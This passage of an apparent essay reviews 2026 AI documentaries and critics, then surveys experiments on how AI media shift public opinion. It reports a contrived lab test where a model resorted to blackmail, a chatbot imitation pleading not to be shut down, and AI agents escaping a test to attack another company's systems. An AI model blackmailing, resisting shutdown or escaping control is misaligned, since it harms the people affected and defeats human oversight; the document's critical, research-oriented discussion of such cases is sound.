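Present harms come third in the film. No one has published a count of the seconds each group received, but reviewers noticed how little time present harms got. In Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, the reviewer wanted more from Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author on *Gender Shades*, whose view of Silicon Valley's politics appears only briefly. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, liked the film but thought it spent too little time on software that makes fake nude images and on chatbots that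 have told people how to kill themselves. The order made this worse, because deepfakes and water bills can seem minor to an audience that has just heard about extinction and then about the end of disease.

### Harris in the middle

The second half of the film centres on Harris's account of two bad outcomes. If everyone races ahead, some people will use powerful AI to do terrible damage. If the world stops, it loses the benefits, and stopping works only if every country takes part, including China. The film-makers recommend a narrow path between the two. Leahy adds that the worst possible situation is several projects racing for AGI at once, and that this is happening now.

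On the Center's podcast, Harris gave a further reason not to weigh benefits and dangers equally. AI might produce both cancer drugs and biological weapons, but the drugs don't prevent a biological attack, while an attack could destroy the society that would have used the drugs. This is a good argument against simply adding up pros and cons, but it overstates the asymmetry, because some benefits do protect against some dangers. Faster vaccine design, for example, helps protect against biological weapons.

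Mowshowitz thought other parts of this section were thin. People in the film claim that the lab with the least safety will win the race, which assumes that safe systems are less useful and that the competitors are roughly level. He also thought the film should have explained that if everyone has a very advanced AI and must rely on it to compete, the AIs are effectively in charge even if nobody misuses them.

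### The company heads

Roher decides that five chief executives hold the power and tries to interview them all. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined, and Musk agreed but never turned up.

Altman is friendly and sombre, and admits that the situation is scary. When Roher brings up children, Altman answers, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." His first child was born in February 2025, so the interview was at least a year old when audiences saw it. He says that OpenAI will make AI safe by releasing it in stages, testing it, and using its lead over competitors to take more care. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI still had such a lead over Anthropic even at the time of the interview.

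Dario Amodei tells Roher that nobody can stop the train and that anyone who steps in front of it will be squished, according to *Dueling documentaries illuminate the promise and perils of artificial intelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. By September 2026 he was telling CBS that the industry needed to slow down. Like Amodei, Hassabis wants coordination, which he says would have to be international.

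Roher was much harsher in print than on screen. In Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, he called Altman the scariest of the three and said he found Altman's views on releasing the technology "insufficient". He compared Amodei's talk about rivals to school cafeteria gossip. In the film, by Mowshowitz's account, he kept the interviews friendly and didn't grill anyone. Mowshowitz thought that was right for an interviewer without technical knowledge, since relaxed executives reveal more than defensive ones. But Roher didn't need technical knowledge to ask Altman why a company that finds its own product frightening should decide how fast to release it. Anderson Cooper had put a similar short question to Amodei.

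### The ending

Roher offers what Mowshowitz calls a fake ending, built around hopeful babies, and then replaces it with a call for viewers to contact Congress, press for an international treaty and scan a QR code for more. Reality TV World counted five direct forms of action suggested by experts.

This is far more specific than the advice about phone settings at the end of *The Social Dilemma*, but it fits poorly with Kwan's claim to Focus Features that the film "doesn't tell you what to do". He was more exact in the podcast, where he said he hoped people would leave certain of only one thing, that "the default path we're on is not the one we want". Wang likewise blamed the race to release AI quickly and said people had been told a lie that it was inevitable. Roher presents this conclusion as the middle ground between the optimists and those who warn of extinction, though it is much closer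 to the second group's view.

The Center also handles much of the follow-up with viewers. Its page for them, *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide, a list of seven principles and an invitation to join a campaign called the Human Movement. The principles include testing before release, legal liability for companies and international limits on AI. Harris helped start the project, supplied its middle position, gave its closing appeal, promoted it and organised its viewers. Google had similarly built a campaign around *The Thinking Game*, though to promote a product rather than a cause.

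### Bender's objection

Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, call *The AI Doc* a vehicle for hype whose expensive look disguises its naive perspective. Bender had agreed to an interview because she thought the director, Roher, wanted to make sense of the public argument about AI. Her main complaint is that he checked nothing and went along with whoever was speaking.

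In one of her examples, a speaker says that AI makes images "from scratch", when image generators can do so only because companies trained them on enormous collections of pictures, many of them taken without permission. The speaker may have meant, correctly, that the software doesn't paste old pictures together, but viewers still needed to hear about the training data because the artists' grievance depends on it. In another example, a speaker notes that language models learn patterns, such as full stops at the ends of sentences, and concludes that AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe, which nobody questions.

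Bender also noticed that much of the footage of Roher's supposedly new third group of interviewees shows people who had already appeared, so his journey from fear to hope to a mixture of both was partly created in the editing. Wang more or less confirms this, saying the structure was meant to reproduce the producers' own experience of learning about the subject. Documentary editors routinely reorder material, but here the order also serves as the argument, because viewers watch a sensible man change his mind as he meets new people and may assume he reached his final position through inquiry.

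Her deeper objection is to the choice of sides, because she thinks those who predict extinction and those who predict paradise are both selling the same imaginary technology. Andrew Orlowski made the same complaint about Kurzweil and de Garis in 2006. Roher includes Bender, but as a witness to harms like deepfakes, which gives her little room to dispute the forecast the other groups share.

Her argument against the forecast is less convincing than her argument against the film. Calling AGI "imaginary" was defensible in 2006. But by the time *The AI Doc* reached Netflix, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, taking some 17,000 actions over two days. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) describes the Netflix programme *AI Gone Wild*, which reconstructed the attack three months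 later.

### The charge of false balance

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, attacks the film for nearly the opposite reason. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, she argues that Roher treats people with no evidence as the equals of real experts. As an example, she says the film pairs Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, with Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction.

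Yudkowsky did write that, but he has also worked on the dangers of AI for more than twenty years. The evidence also does not clearly favour one side, since scientists as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree about the risk. A film that left out the worried side would misrepresent the field.

Weiss-Blatt makes a stronger case about what Roher leaves out. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike to enforce an international ban. Leahy has proposed a 20-year pause in a plan called *A Narrow Path*. She accuses the film of making them look more moderate than they are. The omission is also unfair to them, because the film includes Yudkowsky's alarm but not the remedy he thinks it requires. Viewers who heard both could decide whether the remedy fits the danger or whether its severity is a reason to examine the argument more closely.

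Weiss-Blatt also reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, gave Harris's Center $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with that risk. The grant doesn't make Harris wrong, but viewers who see him as the reasonable man between two camps would want to know that one camp has funded his organisation. Weiss-Blatt adds that Ladish is also connected to the Center.

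She also accuses Harris of contradicting himself about cancer. He looks moved when Roher talks about his father's treatment, yet in 2023 he told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that he wouldn't accept a cure for his own mother if it meant that everyone died a year later. The charge fails because almost anybody would refuse that trade. People disagree about whether developing AI actually involves it.

### Mowshowitz's defence

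Mowshowitz calls the film brilliant, mainly because he believes Roher. He thinks Roher is open about searching for optimists in order to stop panicking, and doesn't pretend to be searching for truth. Each speaker sways Roher, which Mowshowitz considers honest because viewers can see it happening.

Mowshowitz also finds the optimists' case weak. They offer little beyond the point that technology has helped before, which doesn't address why a more capable mind would stay under control. Since Verdon himself called the film fairly balanced, Mowshowitz concludes that his side had its say and that outsiders can now see the optimists have no good arguments for being unworried.

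The audience sees at most 2 percent of the transcripts, so viewers can't tell a group without arguments from one whose arguments the editors cut. Mowshowitz himself cites the economist Robin Hanson's point that better arguments exist. Praise from Verdon and from Yudkowsky's institute shows that both liked how they came across, not that anybody tested what they said. Aella, another viewer Mowshowitz mentions, left annoyed with the optimists for making no arguments.

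Mowshowitz remarks that people who call the film propaganda disagree about which side it favours. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) objected to the equal credence Roher gives to executives with a huge financial stake, while Weiss-Blatt objected to the time he gives the people frightened of them. Both reviewers are describing the same habit of letting each group speak at length without anyone answering it, so their disagreement doesn't show that the film is fair.

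The film-makers chose that habit on purpose. They ended every interview by asking how they could ruin a documentary about AI. Some interviewees warned them against making a killer-robot movie, and others against failing to see that the whole thing was hype to raise share prices, so Bender's objection can't have surprised them. Wang said that if any camp felt ignored, people would be "actively fighting to tear down this movie". Tremper called the film a first date, meant only to get viewers to a second one. Kwan feared AI would become another deadlocked issue in American politics, and thought companies would do as they liked while everyone else argued.

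These are good reasons for a gentle tone and leaving big questions open, but they don't excuse factual errors, which a caption could have corrected without offending any camp.

### Three disputed claims

Weiss-Blatt picks out three claims as misleading or false, and they hold up to different degrees.

Leahy tells Roher that selling a sandwich to the public involves more regulation than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt answers with a long list of laws that apply to AI, including those on discrimination, consumer protection and privacy, and quotes Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, saying that existing laws cover it. Leahy's claim is wrong as a count of laws, but he was talking about development, and most of the laws on her list apply to what a company does with a system or to the harm it causes. A sandwich shop normally needs a permit before it opens and then faces inspections.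 When the film came out, no American federal law required a company to get permission before it trained or released a powerful model. Leahy could accurately have said that selling sandwiches requires a licence and releasing an AI model does not. His broader claim was already going out of date, because California had begun requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the European Union had its own rules for general-purpose models.

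The second claim comes from the journalist Karen Hao, who says that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt responds that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. She also cites a Washington Post comparison from Maricopa County, Arizona, where data centres used 905 million gallons in a year, about 3 percent of the 29 billion used by golf courses. Weiss-Blatt puts the data centres' share of the county's total at 0.1 percent. These numbers undermine any general claim that AI is draining the water supply. Hao's narrower claim could still be true, because a town with one small reservoir can run short while its county has plenty, but she should have named a place where this could happen. Weiss-Blatt also writes that most of the water returns to its source unchanged, which can't be true of evaporative cooling, a common method.

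The third is Anthropic's blackmail test, which *60 Minutes* had also covered. Roher asks whether anybody taught the model to blackmail, and Ladish replies, "No, it learned to do that on its own." Ladish is right that nobody trained the model to do it, but Weiss-Blatt rightly objects that his answer leaves out the researchers, who by her account went through hundreds of prompts and put the model under strong pressure until blackmail became its usual response. Such tests are contrived on purpose, like crash tests, and this one shows what the model can do under such pressure but can't show how often that would happen in an office.

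The film seems to have left some viewers thinking that an AI had blackmailed a real executive. In his report from the premiere, Silverstein wrote that an AI system had learned to blackmail a chief executive "because it feared it would be replaced". Tallerico mentioned the AI that decided to use blackmail to keep itself alive. Neither writer said that the blackmail took place in an invented company.

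### Who saw it

Focus Features opened the film in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026) records $646,020 for the first weekend and $1,271,825 in total after two weeks. At about $12 a ticket, the total is a little over 100,000 admissions. The opening weekend averaged about 23 tickets a day per cinema, although Kwan had urged people to see the film in a full cinema so that they could laugh, cry and gasp together.

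The film was released for home viewing on 14 April and then went to the streaming service Peacock. It was on Netflix by 15 September, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the news. In *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), the Center for Humane Technology wrote that hundreds of millions of people could now see it, which is a count of possible viewers. The box-office total is the only firm public measure of the film's audience, and it is tiny beside the 300 million views of *The Thinking Game*, even if advertising bought many of those.

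Screenings also prompted discussion of subjects the film had covered only briefly. After one at Dartmouth College in May, a panel turned from superintelligence to who builds and regulates AI and who benefits from it, according to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026). By the autumn, Roher sounded less optimistic. "I'm really scared," he said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies.

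### The other Sam Altman

Viewers can easily confuse Roher's Altman interview with *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, a film by Adam Bhala Lough from the same period. Lough spent months asking Altman for an interview and got no reply, so he paid an engineer in India to build an imitation. The film stars this "Sam Bot", which copies Altman's slow, soothing way of talking. Lough took the idea from OpenAI, which had released a voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson after she refused to lend the company hers. His lawyers warned him about the risk, but he thought the Johansson affair made him nearly "bulletproof".

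According to the Associated Press, the bot shows AI's tendency to manipulate people and protect itself when it pleads with Lough not to switch it off permanently and appeals to the greater good. The scene is eerie, but it is weak evidence of that tendency. Lough had commissioned an imitation of a man who constantly tells audiences that AI will benefit humanity, and a good imitation would make that appeal whether or not it wanted to survive. Anthropic's researchers at least repeated their test across many models. Lough eventually decided to give the bot to Altman and doesn't know what became of it.

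### Ghost in the Machine

Veatch's film also began with an image generator. A friend signed her up for a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video tool. She told anlen and Cizek, in *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in 'Ghost in the Machine'*, that the results were full of racial stereotypes and that a woman in a coffee shop lost more of her clothes with each new version. Veatch assumed the company was unaware of the problem and sent it research she had collected, but she came away believing that it didn't care.

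She couldn't find funding, so she paid for most of the film herself and recorded nearly 40 interviews over Zoom. She says money is scarce for films critical of technology now that technology companies own so much of film distribution. She also says that meeting the style guidelines of Netflix or HBO costs at least $1 million.

Veatch also chose to leave out the industry. Bui's *Could AI Make This Documentary?* quotes her as saying she "wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices". In her view, films that include technology executives always conclude that the boys should keep building their toys. That is a little unfair to *The AI Doc*, which ends with a call for a treaty, though Roher accepts that the technology is here to stay.

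With scholars in place of builders, the questions change. Hardly anyone in Roher's film asks where the word "intelligence" came from, because his speakers need it to describe what they are building or fear. Veatch's speakers start there. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Karl Pearson and other founders of modern statistics developed their methods to serve eugenics, the movement to "improve" populations by controlling who has children.
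2. Machine learning grew out of those methods.
3. William Shockley, who brought silicon to Silicon Valley, proposed on television to pay people to be sterilised, so the region's founding figures shared these ideas.
4. John McCarthy and his colleagues chose the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s to explain their work to people who might fund it.
5. Talk of superintelligence continues both traditions, by ranking minds on one scale and by attracting investors.

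The film then moves to the present. Its subjects include the Kenyan workers who sort and moderate often disturbing data for low pay, and the water and electricity that data centres use.

Much of the history is sound. Francis Galton, Pearson's mentor, coined the word "eugenics" and the statistical term "regression", which came from a study of the heights of parents and their children. Pearson's correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils' marks in different subjects were correlated and inferred a single "general intelligence" behind them. Eugenicists soon used tests of general intelligence to decide who was unfit. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" resembles Spearman's because both rest on the idea of one ability that shows up in every task.

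### Objections to Veatch's thesis

Bad origins don't make a method false. Pearson's formula gives the same answer whoever uses it, and researchers rely on such methods to test vaccines. Buolamwini and Gebru also used statistics when they measured how much worse face software did on darker-skinned women. The summary by anlen and Cizek, that people constructed the field of statistics to justify white supremacy, can't explain why the field is useful for exposing it.

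The idea of intelligence is easier to challenge than the mathematics. If a person, a crow and a chatbot can't be placed on a single scale, it isn't clear what "smarter than humans at everything" means. But people who worry about AI can restate their fear without the word "intelligence". They can talk about systems that are better than people at persuading, hacking and planning, each of which can be measured separately.

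Veatch goes further and calls it a lie that a computer can think or will replace humanity. Adams (2026), in *"Ghost in the Machine" Is a Documentary*, reports that the film similarly concludes that AI is nothing more than a marketing tagline. This part of the film aged quickly. A label invented to win grants can still come to describe something that works, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so regardless of what anyone called them.

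One reviewer called *Ghost in the Machine* behind the times at its premiere. Muldowney and Bender replied that history doesn't go out of date when companies change their marketing. That is a good defense of the film's material on Pearson and Shockley, but not of its claims about what the technology can do now, which do go out of date. They also praised the film for leaving viewers better informed, though Bender is one of its interviewees, as she is in Roher's *The AI Doc*.

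Nobody in the film answers this argument. Bui found the link with eugenics the most original part but thought the essay form limited how far it went. An engineer could have pointed out the difference between the origins of regression and its uses, or explained what OpenAI had tried to do about Sora's stereotypes. Veatch might reasonably reply that technology executives already get to speak in every other film. So Bender appears in *Ghost in the Machine* with people who mostly agree with her and in *The AI Doc* with people who never respond to her, and neither director filmed her arguing with someone like Yudkowsky. The directors themselves have met in *Beyond the Hype*, a Sundance Collab session.

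The two films' use of AI images is also the opposite of what their politics might suggest. Tyrell used handmade animation and puppets because he wanted viewers to see fingerprints and small mistakes, he told POV in *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*. Veatch, who detests AI, used AI images as a running joke, including a dancing jug of Kool-Aid. Her friends and family couldn't tell which pictures were real, so she labelled them "AI" or "NOT AI" in the corner. At the end of her film, the philosopher Jonathan Flowers asks why anyone needs AI in anything, which is more or less what Weizenbaum asked in *Plug & Pray*. After the premiere, Bender suggested demanding a reason for automating any task and strengthening regulation and labour protections.

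By autumn *Ghost in the Machine* was streaming on PBS's documentary channel on YouTube and on Amazon, according to its website. Both services belong to technology companies, which supports what Veatch had said about distribution. It also shows that such companies will carry a film that attacks them.

### Geoffrey Hinton's film

A third documentary, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, appeared at the Tribeca festival in June. Weitzman (2026), in *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*, found it ominous, enlightening and anxiety-provoking, and advised readers not to trust the title. Holt spent a lot of time with Hinton, who by then had a Nobel Prize as well as a Turing Award. In the interview *Nick Holt on Tribeca Doc 'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About'*, Holt contrasts Hinton's effort to warn people with others who are "putting the pedal down as fast as they can". He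 asks Hinton what his exacting father, a well-known entomologist, would have thought of the Nobel, and Hinton guesses that he would have been pleased but slightly envious. Like Ptolemy's film about Kurzweil and his father, Holt's film presents a forecast through the forecaster's family, but Hinton fears the future he helped to make.

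## What experiments show about the effect on viewers

Daniel Kwan hoped that people would leave *The AI Doc* certain that the world is on the wrong path with AI. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the effect of a full-length AI documentary by randomly assigning people to watch it or something else. The Radboud interviews about *Coded Bias* concern a whole film but can't measure how much it changed anyone. The other evidence comes from headlines and short clips about AI, a film about American politics, one live talk, tests of campaign messages, and opinion polls.

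These designs differ a lot in what they can prove. The table runs roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

| Design | What researchers do | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment with a placebo and a follow-up | Assign people by chance to the film or to an unrelated film of the same length, then question everyone days or weeks later | People who drop out |
| Randomised experiment measured at once | Assign people by chance to different texts or clips and question them straight away | Effects that fade within days |
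| Pre/post survey | Question the same people before and after, often with no comparison group | Anything else that changes their answers |
| Message test or focus group | Ask which messages people find convincing | Liking a message isn't the same as acting on it |
| Repeated opinion poll | Ask the public the same question months apart | Everything else in the news |

### A trial of a 50-minute film

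The best model for testing an AI documentary is a trial of a documentary about a workshop where Democrats and Republicans met soon after the 2016 election. In the summer of 2022, Ankori-Karlinsky, Blair and colleagues (2025), in *Content that’s as good as contact?*, randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans from an online panel to watch either the 50-minute workshop film or an equally long nature documentary about migrating wildebeest.

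The control group watched a film about wildebeest. Both groups spent the same amount of time and received the same pay, so any difference between them should come from what they watched.

The main risk to the experiment was that people would drop out. If the most hostile partisans quit halfway through and the friendlier ones stayed, a film would seem to reduce hostility even if it changed nobody. The researchers therefore warned people twice, before assigning them to groups, that they might have to watch for 50 minutes, and offered a $20 gift card. More people still dropped out of the two long-film groups than the others, but the rates in those two were similar, so the comparison between them was still fair.

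Five days later, on average, people who had seen the workshop film scored 0.14 standard deviations lower than wildebeest viewers on an index of hostility towards the other party. If 100 wildebeest viewers were ranked from least to most hostile, the average workshop viewer would rank about 44th instead of 50th. Workshop viewers were also 7.7 percentage points more likely to click a newsletter sign-up link from the organisation that ran the workshop, but they were no more willing to donate some of their pay.

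After 50 days, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero, though it may have persisted. The estimate was still 82 percent as large as the first one, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to nearly twice the original effect. By then the two groups had also lost participants at different rates. Earlier research on live workshops of this kind recorded effects that lasted at least six months, so a discussion after a screening may do more than the screening alone.

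The researchers also tested two five-minute cuts of the film. They found no evidence that the full version reduced hostility more than the short ones, but it was better at getting people to sign up for a newsletter and at convincing them that dialogue works. These comparisons are only suggestive because dropout differed between the long and short versions. If the pattern holds for films about AI, a good clip of Geoffrey Hinton might change opinions as much as a feature film, while the feature might be better at getting people to take a next step.

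The film's makers wanted evidence to support distributing it more widely. But the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance and reported the ones that failed, including one that the film would make people less tolerant of anti-democratic tactics.

The same design would suit AI documentaries well. Researchers could assign people to watch *The AI Doc*, *The Thinking Game* or the wildebeest film, then ask them weeks later what they think of the risk from AI and whether they have contacted a politician. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations takes about 800 people in each group. Comparing two of the films would therefore take 1,600 people, and paying them $40 each would cost $64,000, plus the survey company's fees.

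### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Emily Bender and other critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read nothing, and each of the others read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI catastrophes, AI's present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts differed in subject but not in writing style.

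Headlines about AI catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Even after reading them, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, about three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, so a single result that doesn't repeat deserves little weight.

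In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments show that readers can worry about both, but they can't show whether editors will cover both, since time spent on extinction in a 104-minute film leaves less for other subjects.

### Ten clips and articles

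The study closest to the films is Alexia Georgiadis's 2023 work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival. Georgiadis surveyed ten groups of 50 adults living in the United States or the Netherlands. Each group answered the same questions before and after seeing one news article or video about AI and extinction. Across all participants, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

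Georgiadis also asked people to rank the events that might cause extinction, and counted anyone who moved AI up the list, or added it, as more aware. The share ranged from 26 to 64 percent, depending on the article or video, and averaged 40 percent. With 50 people per item, each share has a margin of error of about 14 points. Some items probably worked better than others, but the samples are too small to rank them with much confidence.

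A CNN clip did especially well. One reader of the Observatory's summary credited Stephen Hawking's reputation as a genius, while another credited the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who also appears in Chris Paine's film. The study can't show which explanation is right because the ten items differed in speaker, outlet, length and argument.

The Observatory considers it essential to teach the public about these risks, so it has an interest in finding that media coverage works. Its participants came from Prolific, an online research panel, and another reader warned that 74 percent of Prolific's users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Participants trusted mainstream channels more than YouTube channels, which may put *The Thinking Game* at a disadvantage because Google released it on YouTube.

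Georgiadis did not question the participants again. The Observatory's summary cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. If that holds here, about 3.4 points of the 6.8-point rise would remain.

### Video and text

Estimates rose more among people who watched videos than among people who read articles, a statistically significant difference. A later experiment, *Let's Get Reel* (2026), compared four ways of presenting a foreign-policy scenario: a video made with AI, a long plain text, a long text with AI-generated pictures, and a short text. The hypothesis was that the video would have the strongest effect on emotions and policy preferences, but it did no better than the long plain text and slightly worse than the text with pictures. All three long versions did better than the short text on every measure except attentiveness.

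Both results could be right. *Let's Get Reel* changed the medium, while Georgiadis compared different items made by different people. An AI-generated scene about a foreign crisis also lacks features of a CNN report such as a trusted channel and a famous physicist. But one reader of Georgiadis's results thought the size of the change was related to the word count of each article or video. That would fit the foreign-policy experiment, in which the long versions had a larger effect than the short one.

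If detail persuades more than video does, directors who cut explanations to keep up the pace may be cutting the most persuasive part. One example may be the explanation of alignment that Zvi Mowshowitz found missing from *The AI Doc*.

### How a rise can mislead

Suppose somebody repeated Georgiadis's study but added a second group that watched the wildebeest film between the two sets of questions. The first row of the table is Georgiadis's actual result, and the second is invented.

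| Group | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI article or clip | 13.5% | 20.3% | 6.8 points |
| Wildebeest film (invented) | 13.5% | 17.0% | 3.5 points |

The AI material would then deserve credit for 3.3 points, about half of the rise that the before-and-after survey reported.

Wildebeest viewers might well raise their estimates of the chance of human extinction, because most people have never put a number on it and answering once gives them a reason to think about it. They may remember a headline or *The Terminator*, and some will guess what the researcher hopes to hear. The old survey about Communist reporters showed how much one question can influence the answer to the next. Without the second row, nobody can tell whether the wildebeest group would have finished at 17 percent, at 13.5 percent or lower.

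Another problem is that Georgiadis counted any rise in a participant's estimate as the expected effect and grouped falls with no change. Suppose 100 people took the survey twice and watched nothing in between. Forty repeated their first answer, 30 guessed a little higher and 30 guessed a little lower. By this method, awareness would have risen in 30 percent of them. A reader raised the same objection and suggested using the average change, which would be zero in this example. The Observatory replied that the full paper reports averages too, and these are the better figures to quote.

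Asking people how much their views have changed gives even weaker evidence, because they have to remember what they used to think. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52 percent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risks after reading a three-minute article. The article used an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, one of the worried speakers in *The AI Doc*. Some of the 52 percent may have meant only that they found the article alarming.

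### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned Soares and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event, asking for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

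Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, while the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more because the answer sheet offered seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median is the middle person's answer, so it could only stay at 50 or jump by at least 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

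People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Had heard the arguments before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups had started with similar estimates. Perhaps newcomers changed theirs most because they had the most to learn, or perhaps they were the least able to spot a weak step in the argument. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts raised more of the objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to support any explanation. The result for newcomers matters more to film-makers because a documentary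 on television or Netflix probably reaches more newcomers than experts.

The audience was far from typical, since most people who attend a talk on a book with that title already take the subject seriously. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their median estimate was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though the researchers were not told to assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded.

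Forty others answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 people who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points, not 6.4.

Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times as likely if the talk tended to raise people's answers than if rises and falls were equally likely. This ratio comes from 29 rises and six falls, and it is good evidence that the shift wasn't random. It doesn't show what caused the shift, because people answering the same question twice could drift upwards for the same reasons the wildebeest group might.

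Soares had a clear stake in the result because he gave the talk, co-wrote the book and the study, and was president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that there is social pressure to report more worry after such a talk. They did not survey the audience again later. The event has one advantage over the films, because someone put objections to the speaker and most of the change in reported worry was still upward.

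### Which warnings campaigners prefer

Campaigners want to know which warnings about AI get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public behind rules for AI.

One study used maximum difference scaling, in which each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times over. This avoids the common problem of people rating everything highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

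Forced choices rank messages, so one finishes last even if all of them work. The test can't show whether the extinction messages would have persuaded people who saw nothing else. Each theme's score also depends on the three sentences written for it. A sentence about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the score of the mental-health theme, which would otherwise have averaged zero. Participants in the test didn't have to sign or send anything. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

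The ranking fits what Trippenbach and colleagues had already argued, that people avoid thinking about death and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. But the researchers worry about extinction themselves and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail with everyone else.

Trippenbach and colleagues also had to explain a counterexample, *The Day After*, the nuclear-war film that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wanted to match. It concerned mass death and is widely credited with changing opinion. They reply that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. If they are right, extinction documentaries will struggle to change opinion until something happens that people can picture.

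OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women before and after the details came out. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down to show their reaction as they listen. In July, Engagious tested the argument that people should worry about AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' worries with the story of the attack, which most participants hadn't heard, and reported a sizeable persuasive effect on both groups.

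If that result is right, television producers have relied too heavily on worried executives. It would also help explain why Chris Paine's celebrities might have reached some viewers and not others. But Engagious also changed the script between rounds. The August version admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them. Any of these changes could have helped.

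Engagious does not say how many people took part or name a client. It calls the optimistic script the "opposition" and says it aimed to find a compelling case for safety rules, so it clearly favors such rules. Engagious judged that the optimistic script contained weak arguments, but someone who believed them might have written a better script.

Focus group participants backed six policies, including mandatory incident reporting and a way to shut systems down in a crisis, whether or not they feared catastrophe. One objection to the Seismic strategy is that people recruited through fears about jobs will want retraining schemes rather than limits on powerful models. A few focus groups can't settle whether that's true, but these participants were willing to support safety rules for their own reasons.

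### Science fiction and killer robots

Documentary-makers, including Paine and Shalini Kantayya, often use clips from science fiction to explain AI. Researchers have looked at whether such images influence opinion.

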